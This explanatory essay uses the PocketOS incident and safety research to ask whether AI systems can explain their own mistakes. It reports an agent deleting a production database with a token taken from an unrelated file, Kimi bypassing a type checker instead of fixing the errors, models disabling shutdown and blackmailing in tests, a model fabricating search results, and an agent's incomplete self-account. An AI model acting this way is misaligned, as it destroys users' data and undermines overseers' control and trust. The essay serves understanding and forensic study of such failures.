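# Whether AI systems can explain their own mistakes

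## What it would take for a machine to say "I should have done better"

AI systems now write software, edit files and run commands for people, and they sometimes make mistakes. When the user asks what happened, the system usually answers in the first person, with a reason and often an apology. Computer science and philosophy both bear on whether such an answer can be true and whether a machine can mean it.

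Judea Pearl raised this question in 2018, before there were many machine explanations of mistakes to study. Pearl, a computer scientist, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s as a way for machines to reason with probabilities, and won the Turing Award in 2011 largely for that work. In *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, a Quanta Magazine interview about his book *The Book of Why*, he complained that machine learning was still "curve fitting" because it found regularities in data but did not capture what causes what. He said people want meaningful communication with machines, by which he meant communication that matches human intuition. A robot without the human intuition about cause and effect could not say "I should have done better," as people do, and people would lose "an important channel of communication".

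Pearl did not spell out what the channel carries, but an ordinary example makes it fairly clear. A colleague sends a contract to the wrong client and says she should have checked the address. Her listener learns which step she blames and what she thinks would have prevented the mistake, which an apology alone would not tell him. He can also correct her if, for example, the address book was out of date and checking it would have changed nothing.

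When Pearl made his claim about machines saying "I should have done better", he meant saying it "as you and I do", with some model of cause and effect behind the words. He had spent 25 years working on a formal theory of such reasoning. Taken literally, the claim was already false, since a one-line program can print the sentence. By 2026, AI systems were producing very similar sentences after real accidents, without any programmer prompting them.

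### The PocketOS deletion

The best-known of these accidents happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. An agent is an AI system that can act through tools (files, code, web services) as well as answer in text. This one was Cursor, a programming assistant, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6.

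Most of the story comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after. He describes a routine job in the staging environment, a test copy of the software for trying out changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that its login details did not fit. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume, a block of storage, at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a digital key, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know that it could also delete things. The agent sent Railway one command. Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production data was gone, along with the backups in the same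 volume.

On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Starting with a three-month-old backup, Crane spent the day helping the firms, his customers, rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane as saying on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive had got it restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway kept offsite copies for disasters, and it says the ordinary backups had only appeared unavailable. It also changed its interface so that deletions ordered by a program become final only after 48 hours, as those ordered from the dashboard already did.

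Crane is an interested party. When he wrote, he was angry with both Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same command and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway's product notice, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), also confirms the point about the token. Railway, as a hosting firm, has its own reasons to prefer a story about a runaway agent, but it and Crane agree on what happened even though they dispute who was to blame, which makes the account somewhat more credible.

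The agent's written statement has no such second source, so there is only Crane's word that he copied it verbatim. Financial Express' *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* reproduces nearly all of it from Crane's post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an entry in a public register of AI failures, uses the word "reportedly", and Tom's Hardware had seen nothing from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

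### How a language model produces such a statement

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around it then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. If *c* is the text so far, the probability of a whole reply *x*₁ … *x*ₙ is a product:

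P(*x*₁ | *c*) · P(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) · … · P(*x*ₙ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose that after the word "I" a model gives "guessed" a probability of 0.5, "assumed" 0.3 and "misread" 0.1. Someone who asks the same question ten times will probably see more than one of these verbs, and each affects how the rest of the explanation goes. Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) makes a similar point about what a model says it can do, which can vary slightly even when the prompt stays the same.

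A model's context window is the text it can take in at once. In a coding session, the window holds the rules from Cursor and the user's project, the user's requests, the model's earlier output and the results of its commands. The rules make some continuations more likely and others less likely but do not block any, which is why Crane calls such rules "advisory, not enforcing".

A network computes with two sets of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, and in systems of this kind they stay the same throughout a conversation. The activations are computed as the network processes a text, so they change with every text. If anything in the system that Friday could be called a guess, it was a pattern in the activations, which an ordinary log does not record. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer or action. A log can keep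 this text because it consists of tokens like any other output. A saved chain of thought is the closest thing to a note made at the time, but Crane's post doesn't include one.

An agent runs the model in a loop. The model writes text that names a tool and what to do with it, the surrounding software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that an agent with access to a company's working systems may act on a bad guess and do real damage, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer.

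When Crane asked the agent why it had run the command, its context window presumably still held the session, including the rules, the command and the outcome. A different model that had never touched the database could have read the same transcript and written much the same reply, so we can't tell from the reply alone whether the agent was only reading its transcript.

### The statement, clause by clause

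The agent begins by quoting a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive, and adds "that's exactly what I did". The rule is easy to check, and Crane confirms that the rules the agent cites fit Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. It is much harder to check the agent's claim that it guessed the deletion would affect staging only. For that to be true, the system must have represented the volume as belonging to staging alone, and that representation must have helped produce the command. The log would look the same if the model had represented nothing about environments, or if it had registered the danger and gone ahead. Abdelwahab's diagnosis differs from the agent's. He says that an agent often does not know that production and staging mean different things, or has a wrong model of the difference, but neither he nor Crane could see the activations.

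Next the agent lists what it left undone. It did not verify, did not check whether the environments shared the volume's ID, and did not read Railway's documentation. These are good claims for a log, because a session with no lookup in it is a session in which the agent looked nothing up. (The model may still have met Railway's documentation in training, in which case its weights hold some trace of pages the agent never opened.)

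The agent then cites a rule against destructive git commands that the user has not explicitly requested. Git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent extends the rule by analogy, calling the deletion "far worse than a force push", a command that overwrites a project's shared history. Most people would extend it the same way, but that is a judgement about the rule's purpose and can't be checked against any log. The agent also calls the deletion irreversible, which the recovery on Sunday showed to be wrong.

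"You never asked me to delete anything" is a matter of record, and Railway agrees with it. The record only partly covers the agent's claim that "I decided to do it on my own" to fix the credential mismatch. No human gave the order, as one would see in a log, but the purpose is a claim about cause, which the sequence of events makes likely. Crane gives the same purpose in his own voice, but this may not be independent support. As Futurism notes, his account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis, so he may be repeating what it told him.

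The agent then said something very close to Pearl's sentence, "I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution." The log can show that the agent did not ask, but not what would have happened if it had, because a log records only what happened. For asking to have helped, Crane would have had to see the question, understand what the volume held, and say no. That is all quite probable, but judging it so requires a view of how the world works.

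The agent ends with a list headed "I violated every principle I was given", which is probably too strong. Crane quotes two rules, but instructions for coding agents usually contain many more, including some on matters such as formatting that a deletion would not violate. Anyone with the full instructions could check. The list also contains the strangest clause in the statement, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". A log can show that a command did not fit its circumstances, but not that the agent lacked understanding, let alone that it has since discovered this.

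By Crane's account, the agent went looking for a token, took one from an unrelated file and used it for a purpose its owner never intended. A security officer would probably ask about that first, but the agent's statement, as Crane prints it, does not mention the token. A reader with the log can see that the statement is incomplete without knowing anything about the model's internals.

### Five parts of an account

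In an account of a mistake, whoever made it says what they did, why they did it, what they should have done instead, and by what standard, and takes responsibility for it. These five parts overlap slightly and are separated here only to organize the discussion.

| Part | What the speaker states | In the PocketOS statement | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | What it did and left undone | No request to delete, no check of the volume ID | The session log and Railway's own records |
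| Cause | Why it did it | It guessed; it wanted to fix the mismatch | Evidence of what went on inside the model at the time |
| Alternative | What it should have done instead | Ask first, or find a non-destructive solution | A sound view of what would have followed |
| Standard | The rule or norm it fell short of | Rules against guessing and against destructive commands | The text of the rules, and a judgement of what they cover |
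| Ownership | That the failure is its own to answer for | "I violated", "I decided" | What the speaker can do, and others can demand, afterwards |

In the PocketOS statement, the agent takes little ownership of its mistake. It blames itself throughout but does not offer to repair anything or promise to act differently.

The parts of such an admission can also come separately. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports the two messages that followed. In the first, the agent reported unprompted that it had accidentally deleted his syllabus and a set of class notes and had not restored them, and it suggested that they might be recoverable from Dropbox. This message was almost entirely a record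 of what had happened, and it was useful, since Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* confirms that Dropbox had the files. The agent gave a cause and took responsibility only after Baude answered "WTF", when it wrote that he was right to be angry and that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness". It gave no hint of what carelessness would be in a language model.

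In September 2026, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, an agent cleaning up a test environment followed 614 folder shortcuts back to a developer's live files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. It told him to stop and read, because "I broke something". As reported, this message was even barer than those in the other two cases, because the agent admitted the damage at once but left the reason for later. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

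### Two first reactions

Many readers of the PocketOS statement took it for mere imitation. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* says that a chatbot "can't actually confess to anything". One argument for this view is that models learn from human writing, and people who have broken something write this way, so an upset user makes contrition the likeliest continuation. Live Science grants that the statement "reads like a confession" but adds that such systems generate text from patterns without truly understanding the consequences, and that earlier studies have found agents appeasing their users. Gizmodo's writer also raises a shrewder worry: after such a forceful confession, the writer would begin to suspect that the mistake was the user's own. Crane's post gives some grounds for that suspicion, since he spends much of it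 arguing that Cursor and Railway were at fault, while the agent takes all the blame.

Crane reacted the other way and treated the statement as he would have treated an employee's. He calls it "the agent on the record, in writing" and uses its list of broken rules as evidence against Cursor. A defender of this reaction could add that most of the clauses that can be checked against a log seem to hold up, and that the proposed alternative is what a competent engineer would have proposed. People also write their accounts after the event, partly from records and in phrases they have picked up from others, and nobody throws out an accident report because its author has read others. If the agent's account is good enough to act on, the sceptic needs a reason to demand anything more behind it.

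The sceptic's case is strongest on the cause and the ownership, because a convincing reason may not be the real one and "I" may not refer to anything that can answer for a mistake. Crane could compare the record and the standard with his own files, so his case is strongest there.

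## What counts as a mistake, and by whose standard

The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated all its principles and that it had not understood what it was doing. These claims are hard to reconcile, because someone who breaks a rule on purpose understands at least that he is breaking it. Anyone deciding whether to give the agent access to a company's systems again would want to know which claim to believe.

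An agent makes a mistake when its action unknowingly falls short of a standard that applies to it. In a knowing violation, the agent represents the action as against the standard and takes it anyway. To represent something in this sense, a system needs an internal state that stands for the thing and can affect what the system does, but it doesn't need to feel guilt.

The PocketOS deletion would have been a malfunction rather than a mistake if the agent had correctly ordered the deletion of a test volume and a fault in Cursor's software had garbled the volume's ID on the way to Railway. In a malfunction, a part fails to work as its makers intended. If Crane had then asked the agent to restore the data, the agent would presumably have failed because it had no access to Railway's offsite copies. That failure would only show a limit of its ability, though promising to restore the data might have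 been a mistake.

Bad luck is easier to confuse with a mistake. Whether a decision was a mistake depends on what the agent knew when it acted and what it could easily have found out. Suppose the agent had read Railway's documentation, found the volume marked as staging and asked Crane, who said yes. If the marking had then turned out to be wrong, the data would still have been lost, but the decision would have been good given the information available. In the real case, Railway recovered the data, so the outcome was much better than Crane had feared, but the recovery did not make the decision any better. The PocketOS agent may not have known that the volume held production data, but it could have looked, so the deletion was a mistake rather than bad luck.

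### Four possible standards

An action can be a mistake by one standard but not by another. The deletion went against Crane's instructions and Cursor's published rules. Using a key from an unrelated file also goes against a norm in most workplaces, written or not. But the agent was apparently trying to fix a credential mismatch, and judged by that goal alone, deleting the volume may have been sensible.

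Another possible standard is the designer's objective, which Pantsar and Fabry (2024) start from in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*. Developers fine-tune a language model, or train it further, to make it useful as a chatbot. Their three broad aims are for it to write coherent language, get its facts right, and avoid harmful or discriminatory output. A chatbot can fail at any of these, but Pantsar and Fabry study only factual mistakes.

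Training can reward something other than what designers want. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to poor training incentives, which come from how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. A model trained this way may get good grades without doing what the designers intended, so "the designer's objective" covers two standards.

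The number of mistakes a model made can depend on whether we judge it by the user's instruction or by a social norm. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, asked models to make a company's funding email to investors as compelling as possible. A legal review in the company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs by adding its concerns to the email. Those runs are failures if the standard is the user's instruction, but under ordinary norms about misleading investors, the failures are the runs in which it polished the email and left the surveillance out.

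Some facts about errors don't depend on that choice. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of reasoning models into bias, the systematic part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In the textbook version of this split, if *y* is the system's output, *t* is the target and E means the average over many attempts, then

E[(*y* − *t*)²] = (E[*y*] − *t*)² + Var(*y*)

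The target *t* appears in the bias term, (E[*y*] − *t*)², but not in the variance. If Crane and Cursor disagreed about what the agent should have done, they would disagree about its bias, but they could still agree about its variance.

### Whether a machine can do more than malfunction

A sceptic can accept all of these standards and still deny that the machine makes mistakes. Babushkina (2023) takes this position on diagnostic AI systems in *Are we justified attributing a mistake in diagnosis*. Babushkina defines an error as any gap between the actual result and the correct one. A mistake also involves the state of mind of whoever fell short, who must have been aiming at the right answer and free to depart from the procedure that leads to it. A man who wrongly believes that an acquaintance stole his wallet is mistaken, but we excuse him if a hypnotist planted the belief.

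Babushkina concludes from these conditions that if AI systems are tools, we are never justified in attributing mistakes to them. A tool has no aims of its own, only the purposes of the people who build and use it, and it isn't free to depart from its function. When a blood-pressure monitor with a low battery gives a false reading, the monitor is in error, but only the person who relied on it can have made a mistake.

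A machine with no standard of its own can be wrong without malfunctioning. When a language model gives a wrong date, for example, usually nothing has broken. Pantsar and Fabry point out that programmers call it a bug when software does not run as intended, and that neither bugs nor hardware defects are likely to explain a chatbot's false statements. The system learns patterns from a vast amount of text, which makes it right most of the time and sometimes wrong, and it is working as designed in both cases. They suggest calling the wrong answers "issues", a looser term that programmers use for any problem with software.

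Babushkina can avoid this difficulty, because "error" already covers wrong answers from machines that work properly. But the term is too broad for a company that runs agents. A garbled ID, a misread label and deliberate sabotage would all count as errors, and the company needs to tell them apart.

Babushkina has a further argument for readers who think AI systems are more than tools. It concerns an imaginary human diagnostician who does exactly what an image-recognition network does. She receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values, compares it with patterns that someone else has computed and labelled, and reports that it is 50% similar to one label and 40% similar to another. She doesn't know that the image shows lungs, and she never meets the patient. If her best match is wrong, she hasn't misdiagnosed him, because she never tried to answer his question, "What is wrong with me?"

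This seems right about the image network. A coding agent differs in the ways that matter to the example, since it receives the user's request in words, can open files to find out what a volume holds, and can stop and ask. Even if the model underneath only computes probabilities for tokens, that may not show that the agent never tries to do what the user wants either, because a description of a human diagnostician in terms of neurons would also leave out her trying.

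The reply that assumes least about the machine is that a role can supply the standard. A temp who has been at a firm for an hour, and cares nothing for it, still makes a mistake when he files a contract under the wrong client. The filing rules apply to him because of his job, whether or not he has accepted them as his own. A thermometer has a job too, but we don't say it made a mistake when it reads three degrees high. The difference seems to be that the temp can take in a rule and act differently because of it. A coding agent can do something similar, since the rules in its context window change what it is likely to write next.

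On this view, a system can make mistakes if it can represent a standard and use it to guide what it does, even if it doesn't care about the standard. This notion of a mistake is less demanding than Babushkina's and leaves open whether anyone should blame the system, but it is enough to distinguish a mistake from a malfunction.

Pantsar and Fabry object to saying that chatbots hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit. They test these words with George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor maps parts of a familiar subject onto a less familiar one. Pantsar and Fabry add that a metaphor fails if the subjects are too unlike, if there is no workable mapping, or if the familiar subject is itself unclear. They argue that hallucination fails in all three ways. It requires conscious perception, for which they see no evidence in chatbots, perceiving is a poor match for producing text, and researchers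 disagree about what the word covers. Confabulation, in the sense of filling a gap in memory, requires a personal past to misremember. Bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech indifferent to the truth, requires a speaker with an agenda. Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call an output "inaccurate" or "wrong".

This is good advice for false statements, which are all that Pantsar and Fabry set out to cover. It helps less with agents, because a deletion is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and Crane can't tell from the label "undesired" whether the system had registered the rule against it. Their objection to "confabulation" is also weaker when the word is used more narrowly to mean a made-up explanation of one's own action, which doesn't require a gap in memory.

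### Testing whether the agent knew

Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by safety researchers, uses this example to show why the model's reasons matter. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for human approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will get around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

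The researchers call the investigation of such cases model forensics. They use a distinction from Shah and colleagues, who call a bad action misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused harm without realising it. The standard for misalignment is therefore the user's intent. Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake is broader than the one above, because it could also include harm caused by bad luck. The difference hardly matters to an investigator looking for sabotage, since unknowing harm isn't sabotage in either case.

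*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, describes a method in two stages and tries it in six test environments. The researchers first read the model's chain of thought for hypotheses about why it acted. They then test each hypothesis, mainly by running the situation again many times with something changed. If a factor *X* helped to cause an action, removing *X* should make the action rarer, and the size of the effect is

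P(action | original situation) − P(action | same situation without *X*)

In the funding-email experiment, Singh and colleagues first replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, and Kimi's whistleblowing rate fell from 65% to zero, so the material triggered it. When they restored the material but removed its ethical content, the rate was 35%. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when writing to the board and in 11% when writing to landlords. It warned regulators in only 23%, which is odd if its motive was purely ethical, since a regulator could do something about the problem. Kimi's own justifications were a poor guide to what drove its behavior, because it endorsed many motives at once and did not cite the ethical one most often, even though that one had the largest effect.

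### Kimi K2 Thinking and the type errors

The researchers' case study of laziness shows how much this method can achieve. It concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes it as the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025.

The researchers gave Kimi a small programming job. It had to set up a type checker, which finds places where code handles the wrong kind of data, to run whenever someone tried to commit a change (save it to the project's history). Then it had to add a marker file and commit it. The project was already full of type errors, so the new checker blocked Kimi's commit. The prompt required Kimi to fix all the errors first, but in 13% of runs it used a workaround instead. Its chain of thought often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and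 sometimes a claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The researchers first asked whether Kimi was avoiding the work or had misunderstood the job. The rate at which it took the workaround fell smoothly with the number of errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. When asked about the same situation in the third person, it never advised against fixing the errors, as it sometimes should have if it had misunderstood. The researchers concluded that the workaround was intentional.

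The researchers then asked whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. A model that knew might try to hide what it had done, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A narrow review would miss the workaround and a broad one would catch it. If Kimi was hiding something, it should have picked the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly, but they never saw this.

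They report real laziness and no substantial evidence of misalignment, but say they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have suspected a test, or found the choice of review confusing. It may also have known that the developer would object but been unwilling to cover up what it did. People often knowingly break rules without hiding it, so the lack of a cover-up is fairly weak evidence that Kimi didn't know.

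In some runs, Kimi wrote that its approach was more proper than the user's, which also complicates the verdict. It seems to have represented the difference between what the user had asked for and what it was doing, so those runs look like knowing violations if the standard is the instruction. But the standard could instead be what the user would have accepted on reflection. Kimi may have thought its approach met that standard, in which case it was only mistaken about what the user wanted.

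### Alarming behaviour with ordinary causes

In the post, the researchers list ten cases of disturbing behaviour that, in their view, had a benign explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions said to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the models were apparently confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the investigators told them that the shutdown instruction took priority, the behaviour disappeared.

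In another case, Anthropic's testers inserted fake defamatory articles about the company into Claude Opus 4.5's search results. The model made up different results, as if to protect Anthropic. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the articles for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. The model had been trained to ignore such attacks. It still failed the user by giving false search results, but apparently because it misread the situation rather than out of loyalty to Anthropic.

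I would not count every item on the list as benign, and one that involves blackmail is especially doubtful.

Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmailed people who were about to delete them. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When the researchers removed this line, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The line was clearly responsible for much of the behaviour, but the remaining 18% still needs explaining. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests.

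### Where the method runs out

The main difficulty is that the same behaviour fits many motives. Changing one thing at a time can also mislead, because causes interact. When Singh and colleagues moved the surveillance from Myanmar to Sweden, the whistleblowing rate didn't change until they had also removed several other motives. An investigator who tested only the country would have concluded that it didn't matter. *Propensity Inference* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), took a more systematic approach. It varied twelve features of the environment in many combinations and estimated the effect of each on how often models took actions nobody had sanctioned. Conflicting goals and threats to the model both made such actions more common. However, this method explains a rate across many runs, while a company whose database has been deleted wants to know what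 caused that particular deletion.

The chain of thought may also be incomplete. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases in which the reasoning gives no false cause but omits an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted the action from it. In these cases, an investigator who takes all her hypotheses from the reasoning will probably never test the right one.

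The question "did it know?" may also have no single answer. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* includes a warning, credited mostly to Jack Lindsey, that one circuit in a model might drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it. Redwood Research similarly attributes much current misbehaviour to "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning rather than intentional sabotage. Such a system represents the standard somewhere, but the representation does not stop the action. It seems too kind to call this a mistake, but calling it a knowing violation assumes that the system acts as a single agent, which it may not.

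Finally, investigators may be unable to repeat the incident. They need at least the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were, and even then the agent may have used outside services that have since changed. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites work that treats the randomness of a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what happened. For example, if a model takes a workaround in 13% of runs, five reruns under identical conditions have about an even chance of including no workaround (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Even a hundred runs would leave a standard error of more than three percentage points on the estimated rate.

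Investigators could rerun the PocketOS session on a simulated copy of Railway's service, changing only the volume's label so that it clearly said the volume held production data. If the agent often deleted the unlabelled volume but almost never the labelled one, that would support its claim that it had guessed wrongly about what the volume was. If the label made no difference, the guess would look like a poor explanation, and the investigators would have to ask whether the agent had ignored the danger or not recognized it.

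## "Should have": reasoning about what the system could have done instead

The PocketOS agent's claim, "I should have asked you first or found a non-destructive solution", was about one particular session. Rerunning that session many times would show only how often an agent in that position deletes the volume. The claim rests on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different and everything else had stayed the same. It is also a judgement that the agent ought to have acted differently, and it seems to assume that the agent could have. Pearl's theory deals mainly with the counterfactual rather than the judgement.

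### Three levels of causal question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. The second is intervention, or what will happen if we do something. The third is counterfactual, or what would have happened if we had acted differently, given what did happen.

In a column for the Wall Street Journal, Pearl uses an imaginary drugstore to show why association is a poor guide to action. A pricing program called Charlie finds that past changes in the price of toothpaste did not correlate with sales, so it recommends a higher price. A month later, sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies have dropped. Charlie's data were accurate, but the previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did. The data therefore included no case of the store raising its price alone, and more data of the same kind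 would not have helped.

Pearl's Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference* (2012), illustrates all three levels with a garden sprinkler. If you see that the sprinkler is on, the season is probably dry, so rain is less likely. If you turn the sprinkler on yourself, you learn nothing about the season, and rain is as likely as before. Suppose you see that the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet. Pearl concludes that the pavement would be dry if the sprinkler had been off, because the running sprinkler is evidence of a dry season, and the season stays dry when you imagine the sprinkler off.

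### Computing a counterfactual

To compute an answer like this, Pearl uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that each determine a variable from its causes and unobserved background factors. Each equation runs from causes to effect, a direction that ordinary algebra ignores. In the lecture's example, a spring supporting a weight *X* has length *Y* = 2*X*, and *X* = 1, so the length is 2. The equations *X* = *Y*/2 and *Y* = *X* + 1 have the same solution. But if we replace the equation for *X* with *X* = 3 to find the spring's length under a weight of 3, the first pair gives 6 and the second gives 4. Only the first pair describes the spring, but someone who had measured it only with a weight of 1 could not tell which pair was right.

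Let *u* stand for a possible set of background factors and *E* for everything we have observed. Let *Y*ₐ(*u*) be the result that the equations give when we set the action to *a*. Then

P(*Y*ₐ = *y* | *E*) = Σᵤ P(*u* | *E*) · [*Y*ₐ(*u*) = *y*]

where the bracket is 1 if the equations give *y* and 0 if they don't. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background factors from what happened, which gives P(*u* | *E*). Pearl calls this step abduction.
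2. Change the action, by replacing its equation with the value *a*.
3. Predict the result by solving the altered equations.

Pearl's example of machines talking this way, in his interview with Quanta Magazine, is a soccer robot telling a teammate, "You should have passed me the ball". He gave no numbers, so the ones here are invented. A robot near the goal can shoot or pass to a teammate. A pass leads to a goal if the teammate is free, which has a probability of 0.6. A shot scores if the goalkeeper has left a gap, which has a probability of 0.7 and doesn't depend on the teammate. The robot shoots and misses. Afterwards, a replay sensor reports that the teammate was free. This sensor reports "free" in 90% of plays where the teammate is free and 20% of plays where it isn't.

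The miss shows that the goalkeeper left no gap, but it is no evidence about the teammate. The sensor's report is, and by Bayes' rule the probability that the teammate was free rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54 / 0.62 ≈ 0.87

We then replace the robot's shot with a pass and leave the other players where they were. A pass scores if the teammate is free, so this one would have scored with probability 0.87.

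The other two levels give different numbers for the same pass. Before the play, the intervention question was "What if the robot passes?", and the answer was a 0.6 chance of scoring. The team's records might show that 90% of its passes led to goals, because the robots usually passed only when a teammate was obviously free. A robot that took the 90% as its chance of scoring would make Charlie's mistake.

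### Hindsight and fault

"It would have been better to pass" is almost certainly true, since the shot missed and a pass would probably have scored. But "I should have passed" is false if we judge the robot by what it knew, which gave a shot a 0.7 chance of scoring and a pass 0.6. If the robot concluded from this miss that it should pass in such positions, it would score less often. In Pearl's example, the teammate complains, "I was waiting for you and you didn't!" The teammate presumably knew it was free, so the complaint gives the shooter useful information, but it is unfair as criticism unless the shooter could have known too.

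Suppose the robot could have consulted the sensor before it played the ball. The sensor would have reported "free" 62% of the time, and a pass would then have scored with a probability of 0.87. Otherwise the robot would have done best to shoot. Its overall chance of a goal would have been

0.62 × 0.87 + 0.38 × 0.7 ≈ 0.81

compared with 0.7 if it didn't look. Unless looking took so long that it used up this advantage, the robot can truly say "I should have looked", even though "I should have passed" is false. The PocketOS agent's "I should have asked you first" is a claim of this kind.

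The robot's claim depends on more than cause and effect. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Why did they do that?*, agree with Pearl that explaining a decision takes causal reasoning, but add that it also takes a list of the available alternatives and a set of preferences over the outcomes. Their example is a driver deciding whether to pay for parking during a short errand. The driver should pay if

P(detection) × cost of fine > cost of parking

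The driver can use causal reasoning to work out the probability of detection, but not to find out that there is free parking nearby or how much he would mind a fine.

The alternatives also have to be realistic. A seriously ill patient would rather not have the disease, but she and her doctor have to choose among treatments. The PocketOS agent would be wrong to say that it should have restored the data from Railway's offsite copies, because it had no access to them. Asking Crane a question was a realistic alternative.

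The parking rule also applies to whether the agent should have asked Crane. Suppose that losing the data would cost PocketOS $100,000 and that interrupting Crane would cost $5 of his time. If asking would certainly have prevented the loss, the agent should have asked whenever the chance that the volume held live data was above 1 in 20,000. But Crane might have missed the question, or not known what the volume held. If asking would have worked only three times in four, the threshold rises to 1 in 15,000, which is still very low. So the agent can be quite sure that it should have asked while being much less sure that asking would have saved the data.

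These figures are based on the company's preferences. An agent that had learned in training to finish jobs without bothering anyone might consider the interruption much worse, and by its own preferences it might have been right not to ask. Most people who say it should have asked are judging it by what the user wanted.

### What the model would have written

An agent may also make counterfactual claims about its own behaviour, such as "If the label had been clear, I would have asked." The background factors then include the random draws that picked each token. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difficulty with a model that writes that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" and letting the model continue doesn't reliably show what it would have written if it had picked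 purple, because the sampler makes new draws, which may also change the continuation. Chatzi and colleagues argue that models are "by design" unable to reason about alternatives to their own past outputs, because they keep no record of their draws.

Their solution is to write the sampler as a structural equation. For each token *t*, the software adds a random number *u*ₜ to the logarithm of the token's probability *p*ₜ, and it picks the token with the highest total:

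chosen token = argmaxₜ (ln *p*ₜ + *u*ₜ)

The noise *u*ₜ comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Noise of this shape makes the software choose each token with exactly its assigned probability. To compute a counterfactual, we keep the same noise and change the prompt.

Suppose an agent is about to write either "delete" or "ask", and the noise happens to be 0.2 for "delete" and 0.6 for "ask". A clearer label on the volume would have changed the probabilities:

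| Prompt | Probabilities (delete / ask) | Total for "delete" | Total for "ask" | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 / 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.6 = −0.60 | delete |
| With a clear label | 0.4 / 0.6 | −0.92 + 0.2 = −0.72 | −0.51 + 0.6 = 0.09 | ask |

So if the label had been clear, the agent would have asked on this occasion. The noise gives "ask" an advantage of 0.4, so "delete" wins only if its probability is above about 0.6. If a slightly better label had lowered that probability from 0.7 to 0.65, the agent would still have chosen "delete".

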